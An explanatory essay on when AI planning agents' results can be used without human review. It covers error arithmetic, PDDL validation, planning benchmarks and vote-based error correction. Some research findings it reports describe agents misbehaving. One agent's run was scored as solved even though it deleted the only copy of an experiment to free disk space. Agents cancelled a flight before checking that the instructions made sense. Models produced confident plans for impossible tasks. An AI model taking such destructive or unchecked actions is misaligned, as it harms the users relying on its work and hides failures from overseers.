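# Will planning agents become reliable enough to use their results without checking them?

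## What a planning agent is, and what separates a solution from a tool

A planning agent is an AI system that takes a goal, chooses a sequence of steps towards it and carries them out with software tools or in the physical world. Most planning agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write commands for other software as well as sentences. Companies use these agents to fix code, file expenses, answer customers and analyse data, and someone usually checks the results before relying on them. Whether that checking could become unnecessary, and for which kinds of work, depends on how often agents fail, how much harm the failures do, and how much effort it takes to look for them.

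### The loop

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by the loop the agent runs. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

A researcher asks an agent to get her to a three-day conference in Lisbon for no more than $1,500. The agent plans to find the venue and the opening hour, search flights, pick a hotel, compare the total with the cap, and book. Its search shows that the cheapest flight lands two hours after the opening talk, so it looks at flights the evening before. That adds a hotel night and raises the total to $1,580, so it searches for hotels again. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how engineers build these systems, divides each turn of this loop into five operations. The agent collects an observation,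 retrieves relevant information from memory, proposes an action, checks that the action is valid, and executes it. Executing the action changes both the outside world and the agent's memory for the next turn.

An agent can search for flights a hundred times without changing anything, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable fare. According to Xu, a well-built agent runs low-risk actions freely and holds irreversible ones for extra checks or a person's confirmation. Anthropic's products let users choose which actions need approval, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

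An agent can fail by choosing bad steps or by carrying out good ones badly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested only the choice of steps, on twelve models that are now at least a year old. GPT-4o produced a correct plan 19.5% of the time when it had to write the complete plan in advance, and was right 57.6% of the time when it had to choose only its next moves and could see the results of earlier actions. For the newer GPT-5, the figures were 74.5% and 77.4%. Of GPT-5's complete plans, 16.4% broke a stated constraint, such as a budget, and 0.3% misread the goal.

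### Solutions and tools

A result is a *solution* if its recipient can reasonably act on it without redoing or reviewing the work. A system is a *tool* if its results become useful only after a competent person has judged them. The same agent can provide a solution for one recipient and be a tool for another, depending on what the recipient has to do next. The researcher with a refundable ticket can use the itinerary without checking it, but a lawyer who uses the same agent to bring a witness to court on a fixed morning will want someone to read the booking first.

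The closest published version of this distinction is in *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing their study of agent reliability. They separate automation, where the agent's output takes effect directly, from augmentation, where a person uses the output in their own work. They note that augmentation gets a "discount" on reliability because somebody reads the output.

An agent that finishes a task has not necessarily provided a solution, because someone who relies on the result also relies on everything the agent did to get it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs and found some that passed their tests but did irreversible damage along the way. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory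 it could find, deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

One system can also be a solution for part of its workload and a tool for the rest. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a pair of models that answer questions about financial reports. One model writes an answer, and the other scores it and sends weak answers back for another attempt. Before deployment, experts grade a sample of the answers that passed. Their grades determine what score an answer must reach, and within how many attempts, to be released without review. With enough expert grades, the system released about 24% of answers without review, at an error rate of about 1.2%, below the 5% limit, and sent the rest to a person. The scores were useful only after people had measured how reliable they were. Simpler rules, which released an answer once the scoring model had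 been consistently confident, either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

### When review pays

Suppose a company knows an agent's error rate, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and the loss an uncaught error causes. Then it should skip review when

error rate × share caught × loss per error < cost of review.

Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its errors, and a review costs $200. If an error costs $50,000, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800, four times its price. The result needs review until the error rate falls below 0.5%. If an error costs $500, the same review saves only $8, so the company should use the result without review. At those stakes, a review would pay for itself only if the agent were wrong at least half the time, and the company might prefer not to use such an agent at all.

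No level of accuracy turns a tool into a solution everywhere, because the costs of checking and of mistakes vary. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a factory rule that the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming described in *Out of the Crisis*. Divide the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. If the defect rate is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is below, none. A television maker was paying $0.30 to test each circuit when a bad one cost $30 to put right, a ratio of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the testing wasted nearly $18 on every set. At a department store, clerks got 99.9% of transactions right, but a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to correct, a ratio of 0.05%. The error rate of 0.1% was above that, so the store did best to check every transaction.

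Deming's "no inspection" still requires sampling often enough to know that the defect rate is holding steady, a condition that matters more for agents than for circuits. Cho and Sun's guarantee likewise assumes that both models stay fixed after the experts have graded them, so a company that swaps in a newer model has to grade again. In the $50,000 case, with reviewers who miss one error in five, the company would need about 750 reviews in a row with no errors found to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%. At $200 per review, it would spend $150,000 before it could skip any.

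The simple rule assumes that results don't affect one another and that whoever decides on review also bears the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops the first assumption. If an agent's later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed, the expected harm per action rises with the share left unreviewed, and the best policy can be to review only some actions. In the paper's worked example, the expected harm of an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Following the simple rule would mean reviewing nothing, but when errors spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

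In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop the assumption about who bears the loss. In their model, an employee decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, but gains or loses less from the outcome than the employer does. The value of catching an error is the loss it would have caused, minus the effort of redoing the task, adjusted for the chance that the redone version is also wrong. A slight difference in skill at spotting errors can switch the employee's best choice from careful checking to none. Because the employer's break-even point is different, rational employees can stop reviewing work that the employer would still want reviewed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a simpler limit, which is that a company can multiply its agents' output but its reviewers' attention does not grow with it.

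### Why a good step can make a poor task

The discussion so far takes the error rate of the whole task as given, but a low error rate per step can still produce a high one per task. If a task has N steps and the agent gets each right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, a trip that takes 20 steps is entirely correct 82% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the probability of success drops below one half at 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.4998.

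*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. With accuracy p per step, the longest task it completes with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, that gives 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps therefore makes the task ten times longer. But anyone who wants to skip review needs a higher success rate, and at 99% for the whole task, the same three agents manage only about 1, 10 and 100 steps.

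This arithmetic depends on steps failing independently and on the agent never repairing an error, but neither is true of real agents.

Errors make later errors more likely, so steps do not fail independently. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of that could come from hard tasks producing many errors each, but Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. They had models keep a simple running sum and inserted false results into the record of earlier turns. Later accuracy fell as the share of inserted errors rose. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

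Clustering of this kind can make whole tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs and the others are clean. In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), 19 models worked through chains of up to 20 dependent requests to business software. Multiplying the success rates of the separate parts predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. Some of the gap arises because the grading did not re-check every intermediate part, so the result shows that the formula fails but not by how much. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but says that runs are more likely to either go fine or derail badly, with no dependable way yet to predict which. A person deciding whether to review the results therefore faces fewer failures than the formula implies, but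 larger ones.

Repairing mistakes matters at least as much. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. Recovery depended heavily on the environment. Programming agents often failed to notice their own errors but recovered anyway because the software they worked on returned error messages, while agents operating a computer noticed their errors but stayed stuck. In a simple mathematical model from Wang and colleagues, an agent enters a bad state on 3% of steps, and each step in that state carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure. If the agent never recovers, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of finding and fixing the problem, that rises to about 60%, even though it errs just as often.

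How these effects add up over long tasks is unsettled. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for every minute the task would take a human. He withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for how long a task agents can do at 99% success.

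### Two expectations

Many developers and researchers expect better models and better orchestration to produce results that people can use without checking them. Orchestration means dividing work among several agents, then checking and combining what they return. Sinha and colleagues argue that if a model's per-step accuracy keeps rising slightly, the length of the tasks it can complete reliably grows much faster. The main example for orchestration is in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), which describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written so that a computer can check every line. Those who hold this view mostly expect people to rely on agents first in limited domains, where the tasks, conditions and permitted actions are fixed in advance, and then more widely.

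Others expect reliance on planning agents to stay limited, first because people rarely say everything they want. Anthropic calls getting agents to pursue the right goals "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development". When Sun and colleagues removed essential information from tasks, GPT-5 declined to plan in only 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%.

Checkers are also in short supply. A checker is a program or procedure that decides whether a result is correct, independently of the agent that produced it. Code can confirm that the hotel is within a kilometre of the venue, but deciding whether it is quiet enough to rehearse a talk in takes judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that language models cannot reliably tell which questions code can settle, and that when code is given a question it cannot settle, violations go unnoticed in every copy of the agent.

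The last reason is the harm that rare failures can cause. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high-stakes work done unattended needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, that each additional nine will be about as hard to achieve as the one before, and that agents built on language models are not on track to reach that level.

That last claim is a forecast, and they present it as one, with a list of ways it could be wrong. It is weak evidence about whether agents will *ever* be dependable enough, and none of the other arguments shows that they cannot be. People can write checkers that do not exist today. Better models will still face unspoken wishes, because the researcher may not have decided whether she minds a six o'clock flight. But human travel agents have the same difficulty, and their clients act on the bookings after a question or two. The hopeful argument doesn't establish when agents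 will be dependable enough, because Sinha and colleagues' formula gives the length of task that follows from a given accuracy per step, but not when models will reach that accuracy.

What people can rely on in the foreseeable future also depends on what they can measure. An agent must complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure before people can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. A firm that books a million trips a year could collect that record in a few months, but a firm that negotiates one merger a year could not collect it at all, however good the agent was.

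## Planning puzzles with a program that checks the answer

Most of the work that people give to agents has no checker, but automated planning, an old branch of AI research, has had a dependable one for more than twenty years. Researchers write puzzles about blocks, lifts and delivery trucks in a formal notation, and a program can check whether a proposed answer is right. With these puzzles, researchers can measure how far a checker can make an unreliable planner's results reliable enough to use as they are.

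### A delivery written in PDDL

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) with a delivery problem similar to getting a package from Paris to London by truck. PDDL splits a problem into two files. A domain file lists the kinds of objects (trucks, packages, cities), the facts that can hold about them and the available actions. A task file names the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start (the truck and the package are in Paris) and the facts that must hold at the end (the package is in London).

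Every action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which change the facts. Loading a package onto a truck could look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (not (at ?p ?c)) (in ?p ?t)))
```

Here ?p stands for any package, ?t for any truck and ?c for any city. The package and the truck must be in the same city. Afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer in the city.

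The obvious plan is to load the package onto the truck, drive to London and unload it. A program checks this plan by simulating each step, starting from the facts in the task file. Before loading, it confirms that the truck and the package are both in Paris. It then deletes "package in Paris", adds "package in truck" and moves on to the drive. After the last step, the facts include "package in London", so the plan is valid. If the plan had started with the drive, the program would have stopped at the second step, loading, because the truck would be in London and the package still in Paris.

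VAL, a program by Richard Howey and Derek Long that the International Planning Competition used in the early 2000s, checks whether a plan works. If a plan fails, VAL reports the first bad step and the precondition that did not hold. VAL is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a wrong plan. A method for finding plans is *complete* if it finds one whenever one exists. A method can have either property without the other. For example, a useless program that never returned a plan would still be sound, but it would not be complete.

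### Why finding a plan is harder than checking one

With one truck, five cities and 20 packages, the truck can be in any of the five cities, and each package can be in any of the cities or in the truck. That makes 5 × 6²⁰, or about 18 quadrillion, possible situations. But if a road joins every pair of cities, a plan that delivers the packages one at a time needs at most 80 steps, and a computer can check those in an instant.

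This problem is easy despite its size, because no delivery gets in the way of another. Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse, is harder because the worker cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a solver may not find out until hundreds of moves later that the push ruined the plan.

Deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete* in general, even when every action is written out for each particular truck, package and city. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, such as working out who can force a win at Reversi on a board of any size. Few computer scientists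 expect such a method to exist.

Planning is hard partly because some plans are enormously long. A puzzle with 30 switches, whose rules force the player through every combination, takes over a billion steps to solve. Checking the plan also takes over a billion steps, because checking time grows with the plan's length. Variables and quantities make planning harder still. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) reports that parts of PDDL range from EXPSPACE-hard, where even the memory required can grow exponentially, to undecidable, where no program can always give an answer.

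Most specialised planning programs, which researchers call classical planners, estimate how far each situation is from the goal and keep exploring from whichever looks closest. One old way to estimate this distance is to assume that actions never undo anything. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that ranking problems by this estimate closely matched ranking them by the length of their shortest plan, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. If the number of situations is finite, this kind of search returns only valid plans and, given enough time and memory, will find one if one exists, though it may run out of either long before it finishes.

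### The finding that language models could not plan

Once language models could write plausible plans, researchers at Arizona State University tested whether the plans worked. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,000 test prompts from two standard domains, Logistics and Blocksworld. Logistics is a larger version of the delivery above. In Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time to form towers. The prompts described the rules in ordinary English, and software translated the model's answer back into PDDL for a validator.

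In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. GPT-4 wrote six steps when four would have been enough, because it moved the red block to the table even though nothing was on top of that block. The plan was still valid, and the test counted it as a success.

Such successes were in the minority. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could run without errors and reach the goal. On Blocksworld alone, with no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and facts with misleading words, which makes no difference to a classical planner, GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600 and Claude 3 Opus solved none. They concluded that the models were probably recalling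 plans for familiar situations rather than working them out.

The models also could not check their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It was no better at judging colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise and improve its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

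This led to a proposal called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of outside critics tests it, each checking one aspect. If any critic finds a fault, that feedback goes back to the model, which proposes another plan. The model can also help write the critics' rules, provided that people check them. The system relies on the critics to reject incorrect plans and on the model to propose a correct one.

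Under this arrangement, even a planner that is usually wrong can provide solutions. If 12 of every 100 plans are valid, which was GPT-4's average, a sound checker rejects the other 88 and the recipient can act on all 12 that pass. Without a checker, the recipient has to examine 100 plans that all look reasonable. With an imperfect checker, the recipient still has to examine the plans that pass. If the checker lets through 5% of the wrong plans, about 16 plans pass, and more than a quarter of those are wrong.

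VAL catches every error, takes almost no effort to run, and doesn't need a person to do the checking, so under the earlier break-even rule for review there is no reason to skip the check.

### Models that match the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues have since overturned the finding about the models themselves. For their study, first posted in November 2025 and extended in 2026, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks include pushing boxes in Sokoban, running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Because the tasks were new, the models could not have seen the answers during training.

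The tasks were also far larger than the old ones. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and their shortest plans have at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no other software, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. In the scrambled version, random strings replaced every name in the files.

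| Model or planner | Tasks solved (of 360) | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, and the gap varied widely by domain. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks against Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 rover tasks against 31. Adding up the better score in each domain gives 279 solved tasks, so running both programs on every task would solve at least that many. Combining them adds no risk of a faulty plan reaching the user, because VAL checks every plan and rejects any that doesn't work.

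*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller set of problems. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms. Two classical planners with a five-minute limit solved between 15% and 65%. The researchers picked problems that would strain the planners, so the comparison favors the model, but 96 valid plans out of 96 is still far above 12%.

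Scrambling the names destroyed the performance of earlier models, and newer models still solve fewer tasks when the names are scrambled. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 lost two fifths. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, but its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a scrambled puzzle from its structure, for instance identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. This happened in four of the eight domains, where memory may have helped. It lost just seven tasks in the four domains it never recognised, so it probably does more than recall familiar plans.

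Changing the names had uneven effects in other tests. When Debnath and colleagues renamed the facts in a set of Blocksworld problems, a model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Chen and colleagues asked models to write planning programs instead of plans, and some did better with meaningless symbols than with words.

The longest valid plan in the Corrêa study was GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for the lift puzzle, which repeats a simple pattern of collecting and dropping off passengers. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often took every tower apart and rebuilt from the table up, which is dependable but wastes moves. Its plans only had to be valid. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and classical planners are still well ahead at it. Corrêa and colleagues did not test problems with timed actions or quantities either.

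The planners also need far less computing power. They typically finish within seconds on a single core with eight gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than a thousand gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run, and Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude. A firm with a well-specified delivery problem would usually do better to buy a planner, but the language models have the advantage when nobody has written the specification yet.

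Gemini 3.1 Pro also left 115 tasks unsolved. Its failures don't show whether a plan exists, whereas a classical planner can prove that none does by searching every possible situation. Without VAL, a user would have 360 answers, up to 115 of them wrong, and wouldn't know which.

### Planning on paper and acting

An agent has to carry out its plan as well as make it. In October 2026, a team mostly at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center compared the two abilities directly in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). The team wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English and kept a PDDL version of each hidden for checking. Thirty tasks came from familiar domains, and the other 20 involved assigning internet traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds. Ten of the 50 had no solution.

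In one setting, a model had to write the complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the other, it acted in a simulator where some commands only return information and others change the state. A command that changes the state returns only an acknowledgement, and if its preconditions do not hold, the run ends, because the team reasoned that such an action could be dangerous in a real system. They tested four models with six prompt styles in the first setting and three agent designs in the second, which made 1,800 runs.

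The best result on paper came from GPT-4o, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) when prompted to reason step by step. The best agent, also built on GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%). The 95% confidence intervals for these two results, 65–90% and 25–55%, do not overlap, so chance in the selection of tasks probably does not explain the gap, although each combination of model and method ran only once. All four models did worse when acting than on paper.

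This is odd, because acting should never be the harder of the two. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove it by describing an agent that copies whatever a given planner does on paper:

1. The agent issues four information commands, which return the objects, the rules, the starting state and the goal. These are the same facts that the paper version contains.
2. It runs the paper planner privately on those facts, without touching the simulator.
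3. If the planner declares the task unsolvable, the agent submits that answer. Otherwise it carries out the plan one step at a time and submits.

The simulator has no chance events and starts from the same state as the paper version, so if a plan is valid on paper, every step will work in the simulator and the last one will reach the goal. The agent needs five more commands than the plan has steps. The simulator allows three times as many commands as the shortest plan has steps, with a minimum of 20. The longest task has 63 steps, so it needs 68 commands, and the simulator allows 189. Every successful paper plan in the study would have fitted within this limit. When an agent does worse than the same model on paper, the cause is therefore how the agent works, not the simulator.

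The agents failed mainly by acting without checking the current state. They checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely verified.

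In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored better on next moves than on whole plans, which seems to conflict with the Barcelona result. But GPT-4o was automatically shown the results of its actions, whereas the Barcelona agents had to ask for the state and seldom did.

Adding a critic did not help. The critic was a second call to the same model, with the same information and no way to inspect the state. It left the rate of impossible actions almost unchanged and rejected so many proposals that 15% of runs on solvable tasks used up their allowance, compared with 0.6% without it. This agrees with Kambhampati and colleagues' findings on models that criticise themselves. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a sound validator between the agent and the world to stop impossible actions before they take effect, but they did not test whether agents would recover after being stopped.

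The 78% and the 40% are poor guides to what a current model would score, because the models tested are old. They were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, chosen because they do not reason at length before answering. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2 and Google has reached Gemini 4, so the tested models are about two years and two major versions behind. In the Corrêa study, GPT-4.1, itself newer than GPT-4o, solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The proof, however, applies to any agent in a simulator of this kind, whatever the model.

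Some evidence suggests that newer agents also stray from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three recent open models, which announced a plan and then carried out the task step by step. On three of four benchmarks, the agents completed the steps of their plan in order in fewer than half of the runs. Software that made the agent keep to the type of plan it had chosen raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on repairing code. Keeping to the plan does not explain all of that gain, because the best method on the household tasks tried several plans and picked the most promising result. Carrying out the plan was also the main weakness of the small models tested on live websites in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), even when the models had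 a good plan to follow.

### Goals that nobody can reach

The unsolvable tasks in the Barcelona study were slightly altered versions of solvable ones. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. In another, the goal was a tower of blocks in which each block stood on the next in a circle. The models recognised that these tasks were impossible in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct answers on paper, 13 were for a single puzzle in which the robot could not pick anything up. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs.

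VAL gives limited help with impossible tasks. It will reject every plan, so the user never receives a bad one, but never receives an answer either. Even a thousand rejections do not show that the next plan would fail. Showing that a goal is out of reach requires ruling out every possible plan, which can't be done by running a single sequence of steps.

Newer models are better at this but still unreliable. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and removed a piece of software that every successful run had needed. They told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 went ahead anyway in 23.5% of cases, and the worst of nine models, the small Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 73.9%. Using separate models for planning and execution lowered the figure to 2.6% for the best pair.

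*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. GPT-4o got both tasks right in 33.0% of pairs, GPT-5.5 in 52.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, in 59.5%. On requests that contradicted themselves, which come closest to an impossible planning problem, GPT-4o scored 14.6%, GPT-5.5 40.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 68.6%. In one test, seven of the models cancelled a traveller's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

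These figures make the 8.9% from Barcelona look out of date, but a bigger model or longer reasoning does not always improve results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of models that give instructions to robots, found that GPT-5.4 often responded to impossible requests with detailed plans involving objects that were not there. Letting it reason for longer made it decline such requests less often.

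Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave models 1,040 questions about planning problems and analysed which questions the models tended to get right together. The results suggested two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements of whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but hardly improved judgements of whether a goal can be reached at all. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have, so the pattern may not hold for those.

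A program can check a claim that a planning problem is impossible if the claim comes with a proof. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a program that checks such proofs for problems with timed actions and has itself been formally proved correct. Users could then require an agent to submit either a plan or a proof that none exists, and a program could check both. Finding the proofs remains difficult. Every solver in the comparison struggled with one of the test domains, which involves mending fuses by the light of matches.

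### What passing the check guarantees

VAL checks a plan only against the PDDL files. In Chen and colleagues' version of the delivery problem, a vehicle can pick up a package only if its remaining capacity is at least the package's weight. If the file's writer had left out that condition, VAL would have approved a plan that overloads the vehicle.

Most people would describe their deliveries in ordinary language, which a person or program must then translate into PDDL. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests how well language models do this. On most of the simpler problems, files produced with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed nearly all the automatic checks, so a planner could solve them and VAL could approve the plans. The files were less consistent in describing the intended problem. The gap was widest in PDDL 2.1, which adds time and quantities.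 There, the translations seldom matched the structure of the original, even though the software accepted them. When the software accepts a wrong translation, the resulting plan is valid for a different problem from the one the user described.

Someone therefore still has to review the rules, but that review stays useful much longer than a review of a single plan. A delivery firm could write and test one domain file for its trucks and depots, then use it for every day's orders. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues suggested that people help refine the rules and then leave the planning to the machine. Chen and colleagues moved the language model's work to the start as well, by having it write one program per domain. Surrounding software allows only actions whose preconditions hold and replaces any illegal choice with a random legal action. Every plan the program returns is valid without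 further checking, but the program may never reach the goal and so return no plan.

The firm would also have to keep the facts in the task file up to date. VAL would accept the drive from Paris to London on a day when the tunnel was closed, unless someone had removed that connection from the file.

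## A million-step puzzle solved without an error

A program like VAL makes an unreliable planner dependable by rejecting its mistakes. Without such a program, an engineer can ask a model the same question several times and act only on an answer that enough replies share. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used this method to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, MAKER, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

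The puzzle was Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had found that leading models could write out the solution for five or six disks but failed every time with a few more.

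### One move per call

Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the software copied both into the prompt for the next call.

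Starting afresh for every move keeps the prompt short and free of the model's earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues had found cause new ones. In MAKER's tests, the error rate on a single move hardly changed with the number of disks.

For every move, the software collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, so it stopped after three replies if they all agreed. Two replies counted as the same answer only if both the move and the new position matched exactly.

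The software excluded from the vote any reply that ran past 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or broke the required format, for example by listing a position that did not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 2 was under disk 1, counted three legal moves where the procedure should leave only one, and went over the same position repeatedly until it hit the length limit. Excluding such replies barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong, which are the moves where a vote is most likely to fail.

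Before the full run, the team tested several models on a sample of moves and used their error rates and prices to project the total cost. Larger reasoning models made about as many errors as some of the small ones, and using them would have cost thousands of dollars more. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team found the service that hosted it less dependable than OpenAI's.

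In the full run, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting. The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In some replies, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

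Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1−p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original is more likely than its reversal by a factor of (p/(1−p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every way for the right answer to win pairs up with one way for it to lose, so the odds of winning are (p/(1−p))ᵏ to 1, and

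chance that a step fails = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues take the same formula from the gambler's ruin, an old problem about two players who bet until one has nothing left. The chance of finishing a task of s steps is one minus this failure rate, raised to the power s.

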